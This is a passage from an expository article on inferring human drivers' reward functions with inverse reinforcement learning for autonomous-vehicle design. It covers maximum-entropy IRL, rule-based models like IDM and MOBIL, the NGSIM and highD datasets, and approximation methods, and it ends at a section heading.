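# Modelling Human Drivers with Internal Reward Functions for Autonomous Vehicle Design

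## What is a reward-based model of a driver?

A driver model is a mathematical or computational model that predicts what a human driver would do in a given traffic situation. Traffic researchers have written such models since the 1950s, and designers of autonomous vehicles now need them too. Reward-based models are one family of driver models, and they use an idea from the study of rational choice. They assume that the driver scores the possible manoeuvres with an internal formula, the reward function, and tends to choose the one that scores best.

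Vehicle designers want such models for three purposes. A car can plan with its user's reward function to drive in a style that suits that user. It can use reward functions for the drivers around it to predict what they will do, including how they will respond to the car itself. Engineers or regulators can also use a model of a competent human driver as the standard for judging how safely the car reacts to a hazard.

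### Scoring the options

A driver is doing 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a German motorway. A lorry 120 metres ahead is doing 85 km/h, so the driver will reach it in about twelve seconds. A faster car is coming up from behind in the left lane. The driver can brake early and hang back, close in on the lorry and follow it closely, or move left and make the faster car slow down.

A reward-based model treats a driver's choice as a comparison of scores. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, break the choice into three steps: the driver imagines several ways to continue, anticipates how each would turn out, and picks one, with better-scoring options more likely to be picked. Their vocabulary is standard in the field. The state is the positions, orientations and speeds of the driver's car and the vehicles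 around it at one instant. An action is what the driver does with speed and steering at that instant. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that describes a vehicle's path over a few seconds, with its position and speed at each instant. Huang and colleagues use five-second trajectories in steps of a tenth of a second.

To score a trajectory, the modeller picks a handful of features, which are measurable quantities such as speed, acceleration or closeness to the car ahead, and adds each one up along the trajectory. Each feature then gets a weight, a number meant to show how much the driver cares about it. The linear reward is the sum of weights times features:

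$$R(\zeta) = \theta_1 f_1(\zeta) + \theta_2 f_2(\zeta) + \dots + \theta_K f_K(\zeta)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the trajectory, $f_1$ to $f_K$ are its features and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_K$ are the weights. The driver seeks features with positive weights and avoids those with negative weights. Some authors reverse the sign and call the result a cost function, which the driver minimises.

With invented numbers, and features on a scale from 0 to 1, the lorry scene looks like this:

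| | Brake early, hang back | Stay close behind | Change lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Harshness of braking and steering | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Closeness to the vehicle ahead | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Braking forced on others | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score for a hurried driver (weights 4, −1, −2, −1) | 1.7 | 1.0 | **2.9** |
| Score for a considerate driver (weights 1, −2, −2, −4) | **−0.4** | −1.3 | −2.0 |

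The hurried driver moves out and the considerate one hangs back only because their weights differ, since both see the same road and use the same features. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) also keep the features fixed for all drivers and give each driver their own weights.

Modellers infer a driver's weights from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), most often in its maximum-entropy form, which makes better-scoring trajectories exponentially more probable and assumes nothing further about the choice. Huang and colleagues inferred weights for one driver on a Los Angeles freeway that put speed above comfort and heavily penalised slowing other people down. Staying in lane at that speed would have brought the car too close to the one in front, and moving left would have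 forced the car behind to brake. Their model gave a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, which is what the driver did. For another driver, whose weights put comfort first, the model gave 88% to staying in lane even though the left lane was faster. Huang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show what the method can express but give little evidence of how often it is right.

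The model can work purely as a summary of behaviour, without assuming that drivers do this arithmetic, though Huang and colleagues hold that a reward comes closer to the way people decide than other formulations do. The simplest versions also idealise drivers by assuming that they see and predict perfectly. Some newer models relax this assumption, including those based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers and expects, and to reduce uncertainty.

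### Rules and imitation

The older way to model the same driver is to write down rules. The best-known rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in 2000 in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It computes one thing, the driver's acceleration at this moment:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

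The first part accelerates the car towards its desired speed $v_0$. The second slows it as the actual gap $s$ shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$, the current speed $v$ multiplied by a time gap $T$ (the seconds the car needs to cover the distance to the car ahead), and a term that grows with the closing speed $\Delta v$. The driver's maximum acceleration is $a$, and $b$ is their comfortable braking rate.

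Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, list parameter values for several types of driver. Their "normal" driver wants to drive at 120 km/h with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. In the lorry scene, this driver wants a gap of about 149 metres but has 120 metres, and so brakes at 2.2 m/s². Their "aggressive" driver wants to drive at 140 km/h with a time gap of one second, and brakes at only 0.5 m/s² in the same scene.

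IDM never changes lane. For that, modellers add MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". It first applies a safety check: the car behind in the new lane must not have to brake harder than a limit of about 4 m/s². It then asks whether the change is worth making. In the notation of *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024), the driver moves over if

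$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{th}$$

The symbols $\tilde a$ and $a$ are accelerations after and before the lane change, for the driver's own car ($c$), the new follower ($n$) and the old follower ($o$). The politeness factor $p$ sets the weight given to the followers' accelerations, and the threshold $\Delta a_{th}$ rules out lane changes for a trivial gain. In the lorry scene, moving left lets the normal driver brake 2.2 m/s² less. Suppose it makes the faster car behind brake 3 m/s² harder, nobody is following in the right lane, and the threshold is 0.2 m/s². Then the driver changes lane if $p$ is below roughly two thirds and otherwise waits.

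MOBIL already compares scores, and it is close to a reward function with a single feature, acceleration, and a single weight on other drivers' acceleration. IDM and MOBIL are also easy to read, so readability is less of a special advantage of reward functions. Their weakness is that the form of the rule is fixed in advance. Huang and colleagues object that such models cannot express much of what drivers do and that their parameters are hard to set. Kesting and colleagues point out that traffic models of this kind also cannot explain why people crash, because they assume rational drivers who avoid collisions.

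At the other extreme, a neural network can copy what drivers do without a formula for why they do it. In a method called behaviour cloning, engineers record people driving, then train the network to output the action the human took in each situation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the line from ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, to PilotNet, which learned from human demonstrations to steer a car on real roads. Behind the lorry, a network of this type takes in the camera image and outputs a steering angle, without listing the other possible manoeuvres or scoring them.

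Guan and colleagues describe two problems with plain copying. The right action for a given image can depend on where the driver means to go, so later networks also receive a command such as "turn left". And a network that drifts slightly off the human's path enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes more errors and drifts further, until the errors add up to a collision. Engineers have reduced the second problem by training on artificially disturbed trajectories, so that the training data includes recoveries as well as good driving. Current systems do much more than predict steering angles, and many plan whole trajectories and keep an explicit map of the scene inside the network.

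A reward function falls between the rules and the networks. Engineers fit it to data, as they do a network, but it has only a short list of named weights. An engineer can read the list, see that a given driver's weight on closeness is large, and change it. Moving the hurried driver's weight on forcing others to brake from −1 to −4 lowers the score for changing lane from 2.9 to 1.4, so hanging back scores higher. A reward function also fits the planning methods that cars already use. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) explains that trajectory planning normally means minimising a cost function subject to the physics of the car and a ban on collisions. A driver's reward with its sign reversed can supply that cost, while the ban on collisions stays in place.

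The claim needs some qualification, because Huang and colleagues concede that a linear sum with constant weights may not hold on real roads, and that hand-picked features cannot capture everything that influences a driver. A neural network can replace the sum, but this loses the interpretability that made the approach attractive. Huang and colleagues also warn that they have only used the reward to score trajectories generated beforehand by a separate procedure, and they leave open whether it could guide an agent learning from scratch.

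### What counts as a good prediction

Suppose a model predicts that a driver will change lane, and the driver does, but two seconds later than predicted and with half the predicted gap. Whether the model was right depends on which level of behaviour is being tested. According to Salvucci (2006), Michon divided the driving task into strategic, tactical and operational processes in 1985. Siebinga and colleagues adapt the lower two levels for testing driver models. They call the choice of manoeuvre, such as a lane change, tactical behaviour, and the way the driver carries it out, including the timing, gaps and braking, operational behaviour. They measure operational behaviour mainly with the time gap and the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed. The driver behind the lorry starts with a time gap of 3.6 seconds and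 a time to collision of 12 seconds.

The distinction matters because a model can have a low average error and still predict a crash that didn't happen. Error is commonly measured as the distance between the predicted and real positions. Siebinga and colleagues note that a model can predict a crash with a car in the next lane while placing the driver only a small sideways distance from where the human actually drove.

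A second distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the model makes a prediction and the tester compares it with a recording of a human driver. *Closing the Loop* (2025) points out that nothing ever acts on the prediction. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Guan and colleagues explain why the results can differ. An open-loop test only puts the model in situations that the human driver got into, so it cannot show whether the model recovers from its own errors. It also penalises a good manoeuvre that differs from the recorded one, and the other vehicles do not respond to the model.

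The gap can be large. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that, in simulated scenes, a driving network's plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in runs the network completed (2.0 metres). *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop test on 28 kinds of dangerous event in which the best of 20 learned driving systems succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%.

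A weakness of closed-loop tests is the behaviour of the other vehicles. When Siebinga and colleagues let their model drive, the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the model did, so only the modelled car could react to the others. Huang and colleagues ran an open-loop comparison, but let nearby vehicles brake according to the IDM formula when a candidate trajectory cut in front of them.

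### The two highway recordings

Much of the evidence comes from two public datasets, both of which show motorway traffic from above. The older is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a programme of the US government. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight video cameras on top of a 36-storey building filmed 640 metres of the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles on 15 June 2005. They covered 45 minutes of the morning rush, and software extracted each vehicle's position every tenth of a second. The newer dataset is highD, for which Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, flew a camera drone beside motorways around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. They compare it with the two NGSIM freeway sites, US-101 and Interstate 80 near San Francisco:

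| | NGSIM (US-101 and I-80) | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Vehicles | 9,206 | 110,000 |
| Share of lorries | 3% | 23% |
| Lanes per direction | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Lane changes per vehicle | 0.45 | 0.10 |

NGSIM's position data are noisy. Krajewski and colleagues report that some vehicles have physically impossible speeds and accelerations, and that some cars driving side by side are recorded in the same lane, so overtaking appears as a collision. Many of the errors occur where one camera's view ends and the next begins, and filtering does not remove them all. Huang and colleagues, who use the US-101 data, smooth every trajectory before fitting anything to it. The highD dataset has an average position error below 3 centimetres in each direction, and Siebinga and colleagues chose it over NGSIM for its precision.

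The traffic in the two datasets also differs. No vehicle in the NGSIM freeway data averages more than 75 km/h, because the cameras recorded congested roads, whereas speeds in highD cluster around 80 km/h for lorries and 120 km/h for cars. The scene with the lorry is common in highD but could not occur in NGSIM. However, highD contains only daytime driving in sunny, windless weather, because the drone needed those conditions.

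Both datasets record each driver only briefly. A vehicle takes 50 to 70 seconds to cross the US-101 section, and the median vehicle in highD is in view for 13.6 seconds. A personalised reward, whose weights are specific to one driver, can therefore be fitted to at most about a minute of driving from either dataset.

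## How is a reward function inferred from recorded driving?

Planning a manoeuvre normally means computing a trajectory from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring a driver's reward function from a recorded trajectory. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form, using a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy that collects the most reward, whereas IRL searches for a reward under which the observed policy would be the best one.

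Many reward functions make the observed driving optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it fits any driver, and multiplying every weight by ten does not change the best manoeuvre. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and used a heuristic to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. More data of the same kind does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out, as Russell had in 1998, that the reward stays undetermined even when the analyst has perfect information about optimal behaviour. They show that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can determine the reward if people choose with some randomness. This is a reason to observe the same driver on different roads, which neither NGSIM nor highD allows.

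### Matching a driver's features

Abbeel and Ng took up this problem in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) because, although they could drive competently, they did not trust themselves to write down the reward weights for driving well. In their experience, engineers adjusted such weights by hand until the behaviour looked right.

Their solution avoids the need to find the true weights. Take the total of each feature that a policy collects on average, with later moments counting slightly less, and call this list of totals $\mu$, the policy's feature expectations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's average reward is simply $\theta\cdot\mu$. Two policies with the same $\mu$ therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the car's totals come within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the driver's, and the list of weights has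 length at most 1, then

$$\left|\theta\cdot\mu_{\text{car}}-\theta\cdot\mu_{\text{driver}}\right|\;\le\;\lVert\theta\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\text{car}}-\mu_{\text{driver}}\rVert\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The car then does almost as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, even though nobody knows what that standard is.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy in rounds, starting from an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the driver outscores every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. The search ends when the margin falls below $\varepsilon$. A person can then pick a policy from the collection, or the computer can blend several.

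Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a simulated three-lane motorway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other traffic, and could use any lane or leave the road on either side. One of them drove it for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five styles. In the nice style, for example, the human and the learned policy each spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. The signs make sense, but Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory makes guarantees only about performance, not about the weights.

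Feature matching also doesn't determine a single way of driving. A mixture of two policies picks one at random, with set probabilities, at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. A car that kept to the right lane on 60% of its trips and never entered it on the others would match the nice driver's average lane use without resembling the driver on any single trip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that many different mixtures satisfy the matching condition and that the earlier work offers no way to choose among them.

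### Deriving maximum-entropy IRL

To choose a distribution over trajectories, Ziebart and colleagues follow a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. They use the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the known facts, which here are the driver's average features. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Any other distribution with the same averages would favour some trajectories without any basis in the features.

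Write $P(\zeta)$ for the probability of trajectory $\zeta$, $f_\zeta$ for its list of features, and $\bar f$ for the driver's average features. The problem is to maximise the entropy under two conditions:

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\bar f,\qquad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1$$

The standard way to solve this is to attach a multiplier to each condition: a list $\theta$ with one number per feature, and a single number $\nu$ for the condition that probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative for each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

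$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+\nu=0$$

and solving for $P(\zeta)$ gives

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

The multipliers are the weights, and $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$ is the linear reward. Dividing by the partition function $Z$, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential form follows from the matching condition and from assuming nothing else.

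Under this formula, the odds between two trajectories depend only on the difference in their rewards. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is about 20 times as probable. The larger the weights are overall, the more consistently the driver chooses high-reward trajectories. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, write the driver's consistency as a separate number that multiplies the reward, then set it to 1 because scaling the weights has the same effect.

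Economists had reached the same formula by another route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that it matches the multinomial logit, which economists use to infer preferences from choices. The two fields can interpret the randomness differently. In the economic models, the person always picks the best option but knows something the analyst has not recorded, so the choice only looks random to the analyst. For example, a driver who stays behind the lorry because the exit is 500 metres away would seem to be choosing randomly if the analyst had only the positions of the cars.

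Fitting the weights means making the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. For $N$ recordings, the logarithm of their joint probability is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\theta\cdot f_i-\log Z_i(\theta)\Big]$$

where $Z_i$ has its own index because each scene offers different alternatives. The derivative of the first term is just $f_i$. For the second, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \log Z_i}{\partial\theta}=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}=\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

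which is the average of the features over the model's own distribution. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f_i-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta\Big]$$

or observed features minus expected features. If the driver goes faster than the current weights predict, the weight on speed goes up. If the driver keeps further back than predicted, the weight on closeness goes down. The adjustment stops when the two sides agree, which is feature matching again, but now with a single distribution attached. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the fitting problem is convex when the reward is linear in its weights, so a computer that climbs the gradient cannot get stuck on a false peak.

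### One lane change, step by step

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. The driver behind the lorry has three options, described by three features, and changes left.

| | Speed | Discomfort | Risk | Probability at zero weights | Reward after one step | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| **Change left** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.330 | **0.384** |
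| Slow down | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.123 | 0.312 |

With all weights at zero, every option has the same probability, and the expected features are the averages of the columns: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.433. Subtracting these from the features of the lane change gives the gradient, (0.3, 0.2, −0.133). After a step of size 1, the weights equal the gradient. The lane change now has the highest reward, and its probability rises from 0.333 to 0.384. A second step raises it to 0.434.

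The weight on discomfort is positive, which would mean this driver prefers discomfort. The lane change happened to be the least comfortable option, so in the formula discomfort accounts for part of the choice. The weights (0.44, −0.13, −0.31), under which the driver dislikes discomfort, give exactly the same three probabilities. Three options give only two independent comparisons, which are too few to determine three weights.

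A second recording can help if discomfort varies in it while the other features stay the same. Suppose the driver later moves over on an empty road and could do so gently, with features (0.9, 0.2, 0.3), or sharply, with features (0.9, 0.8, 0.3). The driver chooses the gentle option, so this scene contributes −0.3 to the gradient for discomfort. Adding the +0.2 from the first scene gives −0.1, so the weight has the expected sign from the first step.

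Fitting can also make the weights grow without limit. Multiplying (0.3, 0.2, −0.133) by ten raises the probability of the recorded lane change to 0.82, and multiplying by a hundred makes it practically certain, so each increase improves the fit. This happens whenever some set of weights ranks every recorded choice first. Recorded drivers almost never crash, while some of the candidate trajectories do, so fitting keeps making the collision weight more negative. Huang and colleagues set this weight to −10 instead of fitting it, and report that this made their model more accurate.

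The general remedy is regularisation, which means subtracting a penalty that grows with the weights. Huang and colleagues use the sum of squared weights times a constant $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathcal L(\theta)-\lambda\sum_k\theta_k^2$$

In the lorry example with its single lane change, the weights settle at about (1.1, 0.7, −0.4) when $\lambda=0.1$, and the lane change has a probability of 0.52. When $\lambda=0.01$, they settle at about (3.4, 2.2, −1.3), and the probability is 0.85. The penalty stops the weights from growing, but it favours small weights rather than plausible ones, and the discomfort weight is positive in both cases. When data are scarce, the size of the weights depends as much on $\lambda$ as on the driver. Huang and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and chose 0.01 after comparing how probable each setting made the recorded trajectories of ten drivers.

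Wu and colleagues penalise the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which tends to push the weights of unimportant features to zero. Ziebart and colleagues give a statistical reason for this kind of penalty. A recording gives only an estimate of the driver's average feature values, and allowing for error in that estimate leads to the same formula, with a stronger penalty on features whose averages are less certain.

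### Why the partition function is hard to compute

The lorry example had three options, so $Z$ was a sum of three terms. A real driver can brake a little harder or pull out a little later, and $Z$ has to cover every possibility.

A computer can calculate the sum for a road network without listing every possible route, even though the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues developed their method for taxi routes around Pittsburgh, a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The computer can start at the destination and work backwards, calculating each segment's total from the totals of the segments reachable from it. The work then grows with the number of segments rather than the number of routes.

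"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" used GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks. It described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted one set of weights to all the drivers. On 7,403 test trips, given the start and destination, the route that the model rated most probable shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the next-best method, which assigns a probability to each turn separately, gave 77.7%.

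Maximum-entropy IRL works with whole trajectories to avoid a flaw in that rival model. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share the first turning. A model that divides probability at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, although the driver has no reason to prefer that route. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a one-third probability. However, the gain over the rival was only about one percentage point, and the taxi study covers route choice, the strategic level of driving, without gaps, braking or other vehicles.

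The motorway case has far more states. If a state covers the driver's car and three neighbours, and records each car's speed and its position along and across the road, it consists of twelve numbers. With only 20 possible values for each number, there are about four million billion states. Rawat and Rust explain that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem that Richard Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Without a grid, the sum $Z$ becomes an integral over all continuous trajectories, which in general has no formula. The computer must also recalculate $Z$ every time the weights change. Huang and colleagues, for example, update their weights 200 times for each driver.

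### Three ways round it

**A local approximation.** Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, replace the full range of trajectories with the immediate neighbourhood of the recorded one. They treat the total reward as a landscape over the driver's actions and approximate it near the recorded actions by a parabola, using its slope $g$ and its curvature $H$. The integral then has an exact solution. For a single action, the log-probability is

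$$\log P\approx \frac{g^2}{2H}+\frac12\log(-H)-\frac12\log 2\pi$$

At a peak, the slope is zero and the curvature is negative. The first term is therefore zero if the driver's action lies on a peak and negative if it lies to one side, while the second term is larger for sharper peaks. Fitting means finding weights that place a sharp peak at the driver's action. With many actions, $g$ becomes a list of slopes and $H$ a table of curvatures. A five-second trajectory with speed and steering controls every tenth of a second has 100 action values, so $H$ is a 100-by-100 table.

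The method assumes only that the driver's manoeuvre was better than slight variations of it. Levine and Koltun count this as an advantage, since the method can then use recordings of a skilled driver who takes every corner perfectly on a badly chosen route. It is a disadvantage when the aim is to explain why a driver pulled out from behind a lorry. The method compares the lane change with one that starts slightly later or turns slightly more sharply, but never with staying in lane. The method can therefore be used to study operational behaviour, but it provides little information about tactical behaviour.

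The method can also fail numerically, because the logarithm of the curvature term is undefined if the recorded trajectory lies in a dip in the reward function under the current weights. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that turns the dip into a peak, then gradually reduce its weight to zero. Wu and colleagues found training with this method quite sensitive to noise in the data and to the choice of features.

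**The best trajectory.** Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used another shortcut in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015). An optimiser finds the trajectory with the highest reward under the current weights, and that trajectory's features replace the expected features. The gradient is then the driver's features minus those of the best trajectory.

This works if the driver nearly always takes the trajectory with the highest reward. Otherwise, fitting can stop too early or never stop. In the lorry example, the lane change has the highest reward after one step of fitting. Its features then equal those of the best trajectory, so the gradient is zero and fitting stops, although the full formula gives the lane change a probability of only 0.384. If the driver changes lane in six similar scenes out of ten and hangs back in the other four, no single trajectory has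 the right average features. Huang and colleagues similarly object that human driving can be suboptimal and that several manoeuvres can be equally good. Finding the best trajectory again after every change of weights is also slow.

The third shortcut is to generate a limited number of plausible candidate trajectories and sum over those, as the lorry example does with three. The set can include both lane changes and lane keeping, so the driver's choice of manoeuvre counts as evidence. The computer can generate the candidates once and reuse them for every update. Huang and colleagues do this in their NGSIM study, using smooth curves towards different speeds and lanes.

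A weakness of this method is that its result depends on which candidates the engineer generates. Suppose the sampler produces "keep lane" twice. At zero weights, the expected features become 0.6, 0.25 and 0.525, and the gradient for risk changes from −0.133 to −0.225, so the driver appears much more cautious even though their driving is the same. Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the range of feature values into equal bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. On roundabout driving without interaction, this reduced the average distance between predicted and real trajectories from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. With interaction, the distance rose slightly from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, though the recorded trajectories became more probable in both cases.

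The formulas that both groups use for training sum over only the generated candidates, so a recorded trajectory that outscores all of them can get a "probability" above one. In testing, Wu and colleagues prevent this by adding the recorded trajectory to the sum.

Wu and colleagues also compared all three methods on the same recordings from American roundabouts. One set had 113 vehicles driving freely, and the other had 233 pairs in which one vehicle merged in front of or behind another. They included a neural-network method called guided cost learning that learns its own features.

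| | Error, free driving (m) | Error, merging (m) | Training time, free driving (minutes) | Training time, merging (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.066 | 6 | 5 |
| Local approximation | 0.23 | 0.14 | 60 | 90 |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.14 | 1,800 | 1,260 |
| Neural network | 3.73 | 1.53 | 40 | 30 |

Sampling was by far the fastest method and the most accurate where vehicles interacted. In free driving it was two centimetres more accurate than the local approximation, a difference well within the spread between trajectories. The errors are small partly because the method considers only trajectories with the same start and goal as the recorded one, so the models had to predict how a driver reached a known goal, not the goal itself. The recorded trajectories were also more probable under the sampling method than under the others, but Wu and colleagues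 computed those probabilities with candidates from their own sampler, which favours their method.

### Bayesian, neural-network and mixed-driver rewards

Current work keeps the maximum-entropy formula but relaxes the assumptions around it, such as the assumption that fitting should return a single list of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with evidence from the recorded actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. For the single lane change, this would give a range of discomfort weights that includes both positive and negative values, which represents the evidence more fairly than a single weight of +0.2. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the reward itself as random, so the same action in the same state can have different rewards.

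A second line of work replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The largest published case, according to Rawat and Rust, builds on the taxi study. In 2024, Barnes and colleagues fitted a route reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The gradient still depends on the difference between observed and expected behaviour, but the fitting problem may no longer be convex.

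A neural-network reward needs more data than one driver can supply. In the roundabout tests, Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 80 free-driving trajectories. On road layouts it had not been trained on, its error rose from 3.73 to 46.7 metres, while the error of the sampled linear reward rose from 0.21 to 0.74 metres. They suggest that the training set was too small for a network. Rusu and colleagues found something similar with 18 recorded visits to a museum gallery. Their 15-parameter reward, which depends on the distance between a state's features and a fitted point in a curved space, predicted visitors' paths better than a neural-network reward with 1,601 parameters. The amount of data in a minute of motorway driving, used to fit a personalised reward, is much closer to that in the museum study than to that in Google Maps.

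A third assumption is that all the recordings come from one driver, or from drivers who want the same things. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort unlabelled trajectories into groups, fit separate weights to each group, and infer hard limits that apply to everyone. Their example is aggressive and cautious drivers who share the same speed limits and lane boundaries. They have tested the method only in a small grid world, with 20 trajectories from two simulated travellers. It recovered the forbidden squares, but it also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither traveller had gone there. In motorway recordings, the same mistake would mark any legal manoeuvre that nobody made as prohibited.

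## How well do fitted rewards predict real highway drivers?

Huang and colleagues used NGSIM recordings of the Hollywood Freeway to fit a personalised reward to each of 100 drivers and one general reward to a group of 20. They then compared the predictions with where the drivers actually were five seconds later. The personalised rewards came closest, with an average error of about two metres, but several details of the set-up make that error look smaller than it should.

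### Up to 33 ways to continue

Each plan the model's driver imagines has a target speed and a target lane, which the car reaches after five seconds. The target speed is within 5 m/s of the current speed, in steps of 1 m/s, and the target lane is the current one or an adjacent one. Eleven speeds and up to three lanes give at most 33 candidate plans.

Two polynomials in time $\tau$ connect the car's present state to the target:

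$$x(\tau)=a_0+a_1\tau+\dots+a_4\tau^4,\qquad y(\tau)=b_0+b_1\tau+\dots+b_5\tau^5$$

Here $x$ is the position along the road and $y$ is the position across it. The position, speed and acceleration across the road at the start and end give six conditions, which determine the six coefficients of $y$. The final position along the road is free, so $x$ has five conditions for its five coefficients. Every plan ends with zero acceleration and no sideways movement.

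Raising a plan's target speed by 1 m/s moves its end point 2.5 metres further along the road, because the average speed over the five seconds rises by half as much as the final speed. The end points are therefore 2.5 metres apart along a 25-metre stretch of road, in up to three lanes.

The next step is to simulate the consequences of each candidate. Vehicles within 50 metres repeat their recorded movements unless the driver's car gets in front of one with less than IDM's desired gap. IDM then controls that vehicle, and the vehicles behind it can react in the same way. If a candidate cuts in close ahead of a faster car, that car brakes, and the next one may brake too. The simulated vehicles adjust their speed but never change lane in response.

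Huang and colleagues describe the outcome with eight features:

| Feature | Value at each instant |
|---|---|
| Speed | The car's speed |
| Longitudinal acceleration | Size of the acceleration or braking |
| Lateral acceleration | Size of the sideways acceleration |
| Jerk | How quickly the longitudinal acceleration changes |
| Front risk | $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the time gap to the car ahead |
| Rear risk | $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the time gap of the car behind |
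| Collision | 1 if the car hits a vehicle or the kerb, otherwise 0 |
| Interaction | Total braking of the vehicles that had to react |

The two risk features rise steeply as the time gap shrinks, from 0.14 at two seconds to 0.37 at one second and 0.61 at half a second. Dividing each feature's five-second total by the largest value in the dataset puts all features on a scale from 0 to 1. Each driver has seven fitted weights, and the collision weight is fixed at −10 for everyone.

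### Two metres after five seconds

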